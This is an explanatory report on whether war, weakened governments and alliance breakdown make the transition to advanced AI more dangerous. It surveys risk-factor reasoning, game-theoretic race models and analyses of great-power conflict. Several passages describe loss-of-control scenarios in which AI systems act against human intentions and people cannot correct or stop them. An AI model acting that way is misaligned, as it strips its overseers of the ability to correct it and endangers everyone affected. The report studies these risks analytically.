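# Does a crisis-stressed, fragmented world make the transition to advanced AI more dangerous?

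## The question, its terms and the ways stress could matter

War, weakened governments and broken alliances could make the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) either more or less dangerous. The question falls between AI safety research and the study of international relations. A government that expects a war has reason to hurry, and one that distrusts its rivals has reason to work in secret and refuse agreements. But fear has also pushed governments into treaties, and a country in crisis may lack the money, electricity and computer chips that AI development requires. These effects can all occur together, so the disagreement is over which are larger. The evidence on that is indirect, because nobody can observe the same decades both with and without these crises.

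The AI transition is the period when AI goes from assisting people to doing most important intellectual work, including AI research. In late 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

An AI catastrophe is very large, possibly irreversible harm from advanced AI. It could come from loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. It could also come from misuse, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen, or from a war that AI causes or worsens. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds slower "systemic" harms, such as the concentration of power in a few hands, which can occur without any single system misbehaving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes recoverable disasters from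 three permanent outcomes: the collapse of civilisation, the loss of human control over the future, and extinction. Researchers call the permanent outcomes "existential", while "AI catastrophe" also covers very large disasters from which humanity would recover.

### Risk factors

If problems such as understaffed ministries matter, they do so by making a catastrophe more likely. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, the philosopher Toby Ord makes this idea precise by defining a risk factor as a condition that raises the probability of a catastrophe without being one itself. The concept is modelled on public health, where doctors count deaths from cancer and heart disease but can also ask how many of those deaths would be avoided if nobody smoked.

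Ord measures a factor by comparing the probability of catastrophe with the factor at its present level and at the lowest level anyone could achieve. Write X for the catastrophe and f for the factor:

contribution of f = P(X | f at its present level) − P(X | f at its lowest achievable level)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 12% in the world as it is, but would be 9% if war scares, weakened ministries and quarrels between allies were as mild as anyone could realistically make them. Crisis stress, the term for these conditions, then contributes 3 percentage points, a quarter of the total risk.

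The contributions of different factors cannot simply be added together. If ending the commercial rivalry among AI companies would, on its own, cut the same 12% to 8%, its contribution would be 4 points. Removing the stress as well might still leave 7%, a fall of 5 points rather than 7, because either change alone would have prevented some of the same rushed decisions. Ord makes the general point in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. The formula also leaves out the effect of stress getting much worse, which might raise the 12% to 20%. Someone who asks whether a fragmented world is "more dangerous" may mean the benefit of reducing stress or the harm of letting it worsen, and the two need not be the same size.

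Ord also offers a real guess about a broader question. In the interview, Ord estimates that eliminating any chance of war between great powers would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. Ord puts that total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. This figure covers nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and AI's share of it is unknown.

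*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's own warning that the estimates in *The Precipice* aim only at the right order of magnitude. *A critique of The Precipice*, by four readers who spent seven weeks on the relevant chapter, is harsher. They approve of the concept of a risk factor, but they object that nobody can check estimates of unprecedented events against data, and they see no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. They could not agree whether such estimates are better than none. Their objection is a strong reason to doubt any particular percentage, but it does not affect the formula, which only sets out what one would have to know.

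Ord is also sceptical of scenarios in which two disasters combine. Two independent events that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance will coincide one time in ten thousand, so a scenario that requires both is usually very unlikely. Ord puts the risk of extinction through a natural pandemic at about one in 10,000 per century. Even if there were a one-in-twenty chance of extreme climate change that made this ten times as likely, the extra risk would be only about one in 22,000.

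This argument may not apply to crisis stress. Some of that stress is already here, so no rare event has to coincide with the AI transition, and the risk it affects may be large. Ord puts the existential risk from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) at one in ten over the century. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he speculates that the strain climate change puts on governments and international institutions might raise the biggest risks, such as AI, by something like a tenth. A tenth of a one-in-ten risk is about one percentage point, some two hundred times the pandemic figure.

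### Three kinds of stress

Crisis stress covers three conditions. Wartime urgency is a government's or company's belief that a war under way or expected soon leaves no time to wait. Degraded state capacity is the loss of a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on staff, money, information, expertise and enforcement. Alliance breakdown leads to fragmentation, which is the loss of working alliances, shared institutions and trusted channels between states.

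These often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A war may give a government emergency powers, engineers and a larger budget while dividing its allies over whether to join. States can also fall out without fighting and without either government becoming less able to run its own affairs. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* recounts that in 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at what it saw as American aggression over Taiwan.

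Capacity can decay in quiet times. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord describes losing some respect for the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the Covid-19 pandemic. He repeats a hypothesis that these bodies had the skills to manage such a crisis a generation ago but lost them over decades of not needing them. If so, an occasional emergency may keep a government competent. Evidence about one kind of stress therefore transfers poorly to another. For example, we learn little about what happens when half of a regulator's engineers resign by studying how generals behave under fire.

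Stress may matter even if it never arrives. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of readers' notes, quotes Ord's remark that the mere threat of stressors such as a "breakdown in the international order" may be a risk factor because it can spread discord or panic. The notes also criticize the chapter for doing little to substantiate this.

### How stress could raise the danger

The most familiar way stress could make the transition more dangerous is by reducing the time spent on safety. Testing an AI system, studying how it fails and fixing the problems found can take weeks or months. A developer who fears coming second will be tempted to cut corners, which means skipping, shortening or overruling safety work to finish sooner. When every side reasons this way, they are in a race, a contest in which each side thinks being first matters so much that it gives up some safety for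 speed. How much safety a side gives up depends partly on how much it dreads a rival's victory. Enmity is the term for this dread in formal models, and a war scare plausibly deepens it.

AI developers can race each other without a crisis. Grey and Segerie describe race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" that makes every category of AI risk more likely and more severe, and they treat commercial pressure as central to these dynamics. Ord worried in 2024 that commercial competition between Microsoft and Google would make it harder for AI laboratories to "pull the emergency brake" on a system that looked too dangerous. The question is therefore how much a crisis adds to the existing race.

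Stress can also change which risks people will accept, even when they have time to think. In an ordinary year, a government might hold back a new system that had a 5% chance of failing badly. If it believed it was losing a war, it might accept the same risk. Fear also affects how people interpret accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a navigation error took an American U-2 spy plane into Soviet airspace on October 27, 1962. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation. According to 80,000 Hours, leaders throughout the Cold War were more likely to see accidents and false alarms as hostile when tension was high. Leaders could similarly suspect that an AI malfunction during a standoff was a hostile act.

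Weaker oversight would come mostly from reduced state capacity. Oversight requires people who understand the test results and have the authority to say no. A government in the middle of a war or a financial collapse may move those people to other work, or never hire them. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers at 80,000 Hours, suggested to Ord that a large enough problem uses up the capacity to solve others, and Ord agreed.

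Agreements also become harder to reach. Rival states might want to promise one another not to build or deploy certain systems, but each would need a way to verify the other's compliance and a way to communicate with the other. Fragmentation can take away both. 80,000 Hours gives the example of attempts in 2022 to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Russian delegation reportedly hampered after the invasion of Ukraine had damaged relations with the West. Cooperation can fail even without ill will. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The world's stock of nuclear warheads could therefore grow from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986 without either superpower wanting that total.

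Finally, a crisis may lead to militarized development, in which a state builds or steers AI mainly for military advantage, under military direction, secrecy or funding. Secrecy keeps out independent researchers who might have spotted a flaw, and some of the systems will be weapons. But an army may also guard a dangerous model against theft better than a company would.

### Restraint and delay

A scare could, however, make governments cooperate. In *The Precipice*, Ord expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger, such as an asteroid visibly on course for the Earth. He later concluded that people did pull together against Covid-19, but only for a few months before the response split along national and political lines. Spending on defences against the next pandemic was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. If an AI accident frightened governments in the same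 way, they might cooperate only briefly, and they would need proposals ready before that period began.

However, one pandemic is weak evidence for a general rule. The subject of the scare also matters. A near-disaster with an AI system draws attention to AI and gives governments an obvious reason to negotiate about AI safety, whereas a war over territory draws attention elsewhere and gives them no such reason.

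The last way stress could matter is by slowing AI progress. War can cut off the supply of chips, and a slump can dry up investment. Governments sometimes cause delay on purpose. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of computer-chip technology to China, and Ord notes that this was partly to delay a Chinese industry in advanced AI chips. Whether delay lowers the danger depends on what people do with the time. Delay may also affect some countries more than others. Slowing one country can give its rival a more comfortable lead and room for caution, or it can persuade the slowed country that it must cut corners to catch up.

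### Reverse causation

Even if AI development turned out to be most dangerous in tense years, stress might not be the cause, because AI can itself produce crises. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI could shift power between states, and that a growing sense of an arms race could then discourage both international coordination and safety precautions. They think an "AI cold war dynamic" is conceivable in the coming decades, with a greater chance of physical conflict. 80,000 Hours describes a similar process between the United States and China. Each may expect AI to give it an advantage, so each has an incentive to race, and racing worsens the tension.

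Stress and danger could rise together even if stress didn't cause the danger. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could produce systems that are harder to control and also alarm rival governments, which then break off talks. Calming those governments might not make the systems any easier to control. A common cause could produce the same pattern, such as a reckless leader who picks quarrels abroad and approves unsafe models at home.

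In discussing climate change, Ord distinguishes between changing a risk and learning how large it already was. Cutting emissions lowered the risk, while better estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon showed that the risk of extreme warming had been smaller than people feared. Similarly, a rupture between allies may reveal how little they had trusted each other and a danger that already existed.

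Ord's formula therefore needs a causal reading. Its second term has to be the probability of catastrophe if someone reduced stress and left everything else as it was at that moment. It can't be the rate of catastrophe in worlds that happen to be calm, since some of those worlds may be calm because their AI is weak. Stress may still make catastrophe more likely. The influence may run in both directions, with AI increasing mistrust and mistrust leading to corner-cutting, and then even modest effects could build on each other. Because the question is causal, a crisis that began for reasons unconnected with AI, such as an epidemic or an old border dispute, is a cleaner test than a quarrel over AI chips and deserves more weight as evidence.

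## Formal models of a race to build AI

Researchers have mathematically modeled one of these mechanisms, in which developers cut corners because they fear coming second. They describe a race using a few quantities, such as how much each side dreads losing, and calculate what self-interested players would do. They can then change one quantity while holding the others fixed. But nobody has measured these quantities for real governments or companies, so the percentages below show the direction and shape of an effect and are not forecasts.

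### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model on which much of the later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and m, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does no harm, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

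A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The number m is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 point to a team's score, so recklessness can rarely change the winner when m is 10 but often can when m is 0.5.

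Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by choosing a level below s − D. If it just manages this, it wins and receives about s − D, because that is the probability that its AI is safe. If it holds back, the leader wins and the laggard receives (1 − e)s. Holding back is at least as good when

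(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

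The lead varies from race to race. When chance picks two capabilities between 0 and m, small gaps are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a gap D is 2(m − D)/m². The risk of disaster is 1 − D/e for gaps smaller than e and zero for larger gaps. Weighting each risk by how common its gap is, and adding up from D = 0 to D = e, gives

average risk = ∫₀ᵉ (1 − D/e) × 2(m − D)/m² dD = e/m − e²/(3m²).

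When r = e/m is at most 1, the average risk is r − r²/3. The general formula in *Racing to the Precipice* reduces to the same expression for two teams. Doubling r from 0.5 to 1 raises the average risk from about 42% to 67%.

Risk rises more slowly as enmity grows. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 9 percentage points of risk, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds less than 4. If real races follow this pattern, a falling-out between friendly states could add more danger than an equal worsening of relations between enemies.

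The teams also gain nothing by giving up safety. In each case that Armstrong and colleagues solve, the most capable team wins, just as it would have if every team had taken full precautions.

### More teams and more information

In the model's three versions, teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table gives the average risk of disaster according to the published formulas.

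| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (m) | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and m is large, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

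A crisis can change both enmity and the number of teams, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose five companies with enmity of 0.5 know one another's capabilities, which gives an average risk of 67%. If a war scare doubles enmity, the risk rises to 83%. But if the government also merges the companies into two rival projects, the risk returns to 67%. A broken alliance could instead increase the number of teams, since partners who had shared one project might each start their own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and others that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

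Complete ignorance is the safest condition in the model. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this condition, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Such ignorance is unlikely to last as a technology matures. Comparing secrecy with openness is more realistic, and neither is consistently safer in the table. For two teams with m = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% under secrecy and 42% under openness. With m = 2 and enmity of 1, it is 33% under secrecy and 42% under openness.

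### Luck and secrecy

In the basic model the team with the best score always wins, but in real research a weaker team may find the answer first by luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a contest between two states. A quantity called decisiveness determines how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. In the paper's formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of victory when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 10.

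More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly increases a competitor's chance of winning. Decisiveness tends to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work. A government that thinks it knows how to build advanced AI, and needs only more money and computing power, will think it is in a decisive race. A crisis could encourage that belief, or could happen when it is already common.

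Whether secrecy is safer than openness also depends partly on how much luck affects the race. Openness leads rivals to compete less if they find that they are far apart, but to sacrifice more safety if they find that they are close. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6, after which secrecy is safer. They illustrate the danger of openness with the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but changed course once it saw how far the Soviet Union had got, and launched its first satellite four months later. Secrecy can also cause a needless race if it leads one side to misjudge the other's progress.

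All these results concern knowledge of a rival's strength. Knowing whether a rival has slowed down has different effects. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop advancing a technology. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, the race ends by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow soon enough to remove the danger. But faster detection does not always help, because it also means that a firm that wants its rival to stop first loses less by waiting. At moderate levels of trust, this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped at once.

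*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again. In the model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

When fragmentation prevents states from observing one another, it may therefore calm a close race by hiding how close it is. It may also prevent a truce, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival has paused has little reason to pause itself. The second effect seems more important for governments that are considering an agreement.

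### Short and long races

How long people expect a race to last can also change who wins it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds. Developers earn a modest income in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions, while unsafe developers skip them and work faster, but a disaster may wipe out everything the unsafe developers have earned. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

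In one simulation, the prize is 10,000, the income per round is 4 and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the income, so speed matters most. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so a steady income matters more. When developers who always play unsafe face a 60% chance of disaster, unsafe behaviour takes over in short races and safe behaviour in long ones.

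For short races, let v be the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones, and p the chance that a disaster ruins an unsafe developer. Two unsafe developers finish v times as quickly as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Both therefore do better by being safe when v(1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/v. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p is higher, above 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, these two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would all be better off safe but end up unsafe. More competitors make this zone larger.

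When the risk of disaster is below 33%, unsafe development is the better outcome for everyone in the model. But Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, and in the main version a disaster harms only the developer who caused it. In another version competitors share the damage, and the thresholds for short races stay the same. Neither version counts people outside the race, who would be most of those harmed by an AI catastrophe, so the lower threshold is a poor guide to how much risk the world should accept.

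Wartime urgency would usually make the race seem shorter. A government that expects the decisive year to be next year cares less about the income it would lose in a disaster. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In one version of their model, two countries cooperate under the threat that if either speeds up, both will do so from then on. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the punishment would then be expected to last longer. But if a crisis cuts off the supply of chips, people may expect a longer race, which favours restraint in both models.

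The model by Han and colleagues can also represent weakened state capacity, because it includes a chance that someone discovers unsafe behaviour in each round. If a regulator lost its inspectors, that chance would fall. This would matter most in long races, where the outcome depends largely on monitoring, and less in short ones, where the benefit of speed outweighs the effect of monitoring. Understaffing may therefore do much of its damage before an emergency begins.

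In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponents had just done, and their attitudes to risk alone did not explain these choices. The experiment supports the assumption that competition itself can produce corner-cutting, but it is weaker evidence about governments, which decide through committees and have much more to lose.

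### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether a crisis makes restraint difficult or impossible depends on which game the rivals are playing, a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Trust does not help, because a side certain of its rival's restraint would still race. In a stag hunt, both sides also prefer that neither races, but each does better by racing only if it expects the other to race. Trust is then enough for restraint, because a side that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too.

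Abraham and colleagues give an exact condition for whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In their model, the first country to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either country hurries, both lose c because of the added danger. A cautious country racing against a hurried one still comes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. Hurrying against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and a stag hunt if it is smaller than c.

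A crisis can move the rivals from one game to the other. With invented values of A = 10, B = 6, x = 0.3 and c = 1.2, the gain from hurrying is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. This is less than the cost, so two countries that trusted each other could both hold back. If a war scare then convinces each that second place would be worth only 2, the gain rises to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Both now hurry however much they trust each other, even though the technology is no more dangerous than before.

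This result depends on whether AGI still gets built when both sides hold back. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, someone always builds it, so a cautious country still has a 50% chance of coming second. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, nobody builds the AI if both sides pause. A side that breaks the pause either wins or loses control of the AI, which is a disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, breaking the pause is worthwhile only when the chance of losing control is below 10%. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect this threshold, because a rival that has paused cannot win.

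Fear of losing the race still affects how much trust a pause requires. Suppose the chance of losing control of the AI is 20%, and that winning the race is worth 1, losing it −1 and disaster −9. By the post's method, a government does best to pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If a crisis makes losing the race three times as bad, that threshold rises to 62%. A crisis may therefore raise the trust a pause requires while trust between the rivals is falling.

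Several other models agree that restraint becomes easier as the perceived danger from AI grows. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only racing is stable when the hazard is low, racing and restraint are both stable when it is intermediate, and restraint replaces all-out racing when it is high. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to the game can create conditions for cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a state consider loss of control worse than any defeat. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. For equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays a small part, their formulas imply three outcomes:

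- If loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Hostility is part of that advantage in the model, so a crisis that raises hostility also raises the level of fear of AI needed for restraint. A frightening AI accident would instead raise the actual level of fear.

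Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma because they leave out the risk of disaster. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety enters only as something that slows capability down, so racing always looks best. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a country's own interest, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise describes the contest as a problem of trust. These writers disagree mainly about how likely and how bad a disaster would be, which game theory cannot determine.

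### Assumptions that could change the answer

Most of these models assume that safety measures slow a team down. If they did not, every team would choose full safety and enmity would make no difference. Abraham and colleagues mention that haste might cause small accidents, and that a public backlash might then stall the developer responsible. Caution might then be faster. Still, some precautions clearly take time, such as delaying a release until outside testers have finished. A crisis would put more pressure on these than on safety work that also makes the product more reliable.

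The basic model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. If some governments mind a disaster less, they take more risks, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that their more careful rivals respond by lowering their own safety. They suggest that autocracies may be less careful than democracies, though their evidence comes from how states treat casualties in war. Desperation might also make any kind of government mind a disaster less. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing project may also run dangerous tests. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, so both take fewer precautions.

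The models also differ on the effect of a larger lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead always makes the winner safer when teams know one another's capabilities. That suggests a crisis could lower the danger by holding one country back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* supports this for moderately hostile rivals, finding that the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But in a model by Stafford and others, described by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the race unfolds over time and a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. Roussel and colleagues identify a similar situation, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints because it sees a small chance to overtake. Slowing a rival may therefore be more dangerous when hostility is high.

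Finally, the basic model leaves out bargaining. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every competitor to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. This makes losing less bad, which affects safety in the same way as lower enmity. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and m = 1, promise half of the prize, and regard the prize going to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity in effect falls from 1 to 0.625, and the average risk falls from 67% to about 49%. States could trade knowledge instead of money. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact, which can sometimes be self-enforcing, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

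Bova and colleagues find that competitors gain most from their bargain when the race is most dangerous, so a crisis could give them a stronger reason to agree to it. But the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise, and governments that have just watched an alliance collapse may doubt that anyone would keep such a promise.

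## Causal arguments about war, rivalry and government-run AI projects

The basic race model leaves out war, espionage and government takeovers of AI companies. Other researchers have tried to trace, step by step, how rivalry between states could lead to a catastrophe. Their arguments can include almost any relevant factor, but they depend heavily on judgement about how likely each step is.

### War between great powers

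In 2022 the researcher Stephen Clare published a numerical model of how conflict between great powers could cause an existential catastrophe. Great powers are states with global interests and the military strength to defend them, and Clare studied the United States, China, India and Russia. The model has three pathways. First, tension short of war could make other dangers worse by preventing cooperation or speeding up work on dangerous technologies. Second, a war could cause the catastrophe directly. Third, a war could leave the world vulnerable to a later disaster or under a victor who never gives up power.

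Clare put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. Clare also estimated a 1% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe from great power war, close to Ord's guess of 1.7 percentage points.

More than 99% of this risk comes from weapons not yet invented. The other routes require at least one very unlikely event or several fairly unlikely ones. For example, Clare gives a 1% chance that a great power war ends in a worldwide totalitarian takeover, and a 1% chance that the new regime then makes itself permanent. Even if the war happens, the chance of a permanent global totalitarian regime is therefore 1 in 10,000.

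The route through new weapons has three steps. Someone invents a far more destructive weapon, someone deploys it, and the deployment leads to an existential catastrophe. Clare thinks the invention is more likely than not, and gives these ranges for the other steps:

| Step | Without a great power war | With a great power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deploys the weapon | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| Deployment leads to catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |

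This illustration assumes that the weapon already exists and uses one value from each range. Without a war, a 15% chance of deployment and a 2% chance of catastrophe after deployment give a 0.3% chance of catastrophe (0.15 × 0.02). With a war, the chances rise to 50% and 4%, which give a 2% chance of catastrophe (0.5 × 0.04). If the chance of war is 35%, the overall risk is about 0.9%. By Ord's formula, the possibility of war contributes about 0.6 percentage points of that, because removing it would leave 0.3%.

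Other values from the same ranges give a chance of catastrophe anywhere from 0.15% to 17.5% with a war, and from 0.005% to 4.5% without one. It is hard to dispute that states are more likely to use a terrible weapon when they are fighting, but the estimated size of the effect is close to a guess. Clare expected further research to change some of the figures by a factor of ten. Several academics Clare consulted disliked the model, partly because it has no feedback loops, such as new weapons making states more hostile.

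Clare's candidate weapons include biotechnology, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons as well as AI, and Clare leaves open how much of the risk comes from AI. This pathway would hardly cover a company losing control of an AI system in peacetime.

The most important omission from Clare's numbers is tension short of war. Clare described its possible effects but found them too uncertain to model. 80,000 Hours later put the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about one in three, and the chance that war seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century at between 0.05% and 2%. That range also leaves out the effects of tension short of war, including cases in which coordination breaks down and someone then deploys a dangerous AI system by accident. Neither estimate measures how much a fragmented world adds to AI risk, because both include dangers unrelated to AI and leave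 out most of what could go wrong without a war.

### Three dangers of a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) focus mainly on rivalry without war. They argue that if the United States races China to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work), the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI.

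A country could lose the race, since at most one side can win and a side that ignores safety may be faster. The United States might also create the opponent it fears. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, since they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Washington has also been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, but if China is not racing now, American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

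AI could bring war closer by making military strength harder to judge. Governments can't count a rival's AI capabilities from satellite photos, as they can with missile silos, so two governments might both expect to win a war. A cyberattack might also have weakened one of them without its knowledge. Faster weapons would leave less time for decisions, which could tempt governments to let AI systems help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. They think automation might appeal most to weaker nuclear states that are falling behind.

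They are less sure that a state would attack simply to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the project, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be an enormous risk if the project looked harmless. An attack could become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the political scientist James Fearon's theory of war to explain why the speed of AI progress matters. War is destructive, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But each side must trust the other to keep to the settlement, and states usually keep their promises partly because the other side can punish them later. If AI were about to give one state weapons that made retaliation impossible, the other would have little reason to trust its promises.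 The weaker state might then choose to fight while it still could. Fast progress also gives each side more secrets and leaders less time to understand what a new technology means. National pride could also rule out settlements that would be good for both populations.

Cotton-Barratt adds that even a neutral forecast should worry people. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is now 0.5% a year (an invented figure) and rapid AI progress is equally likely to divide or multiply it by ten. The risk would either fall by 0.45 percentage points or rise by 4.5, so on average it would be about 2.5% a year, five times the starting figure.

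Cotton-Barratt describes one way AI progress and crisis stress could feed each other. Cotton-Barratt expects that most technological knowledge would survive a nuclear war, but that the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, with stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI and less interest in being careful.

### Does rivalry weaken safety?

The remaining danger, loss of control, depends on how rivalry affects safety work. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert time, money and staff from research on controlling AI, and to increase secrecy and resistance to regulation.

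Resistance to regulation is the easiest of these to observe. American critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of falling behind competitors. But some of this resistance would probably remain even if the US and China fully reconciled, because much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have their own reasons to oppose regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats to get policies they wanted.

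Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Developers can therefore be careless even without a war scare. Rivalry between states probably matters most when a government would otherwise have made companies slow down but decides that doing so is too risky.

Fear of a rival could also lead officials to knowingly accept greater risks. In a warning quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might similarly accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. This is a conjecture about how officials would reason, but some people who used the slogan did consider defeat worse than nuclear war.

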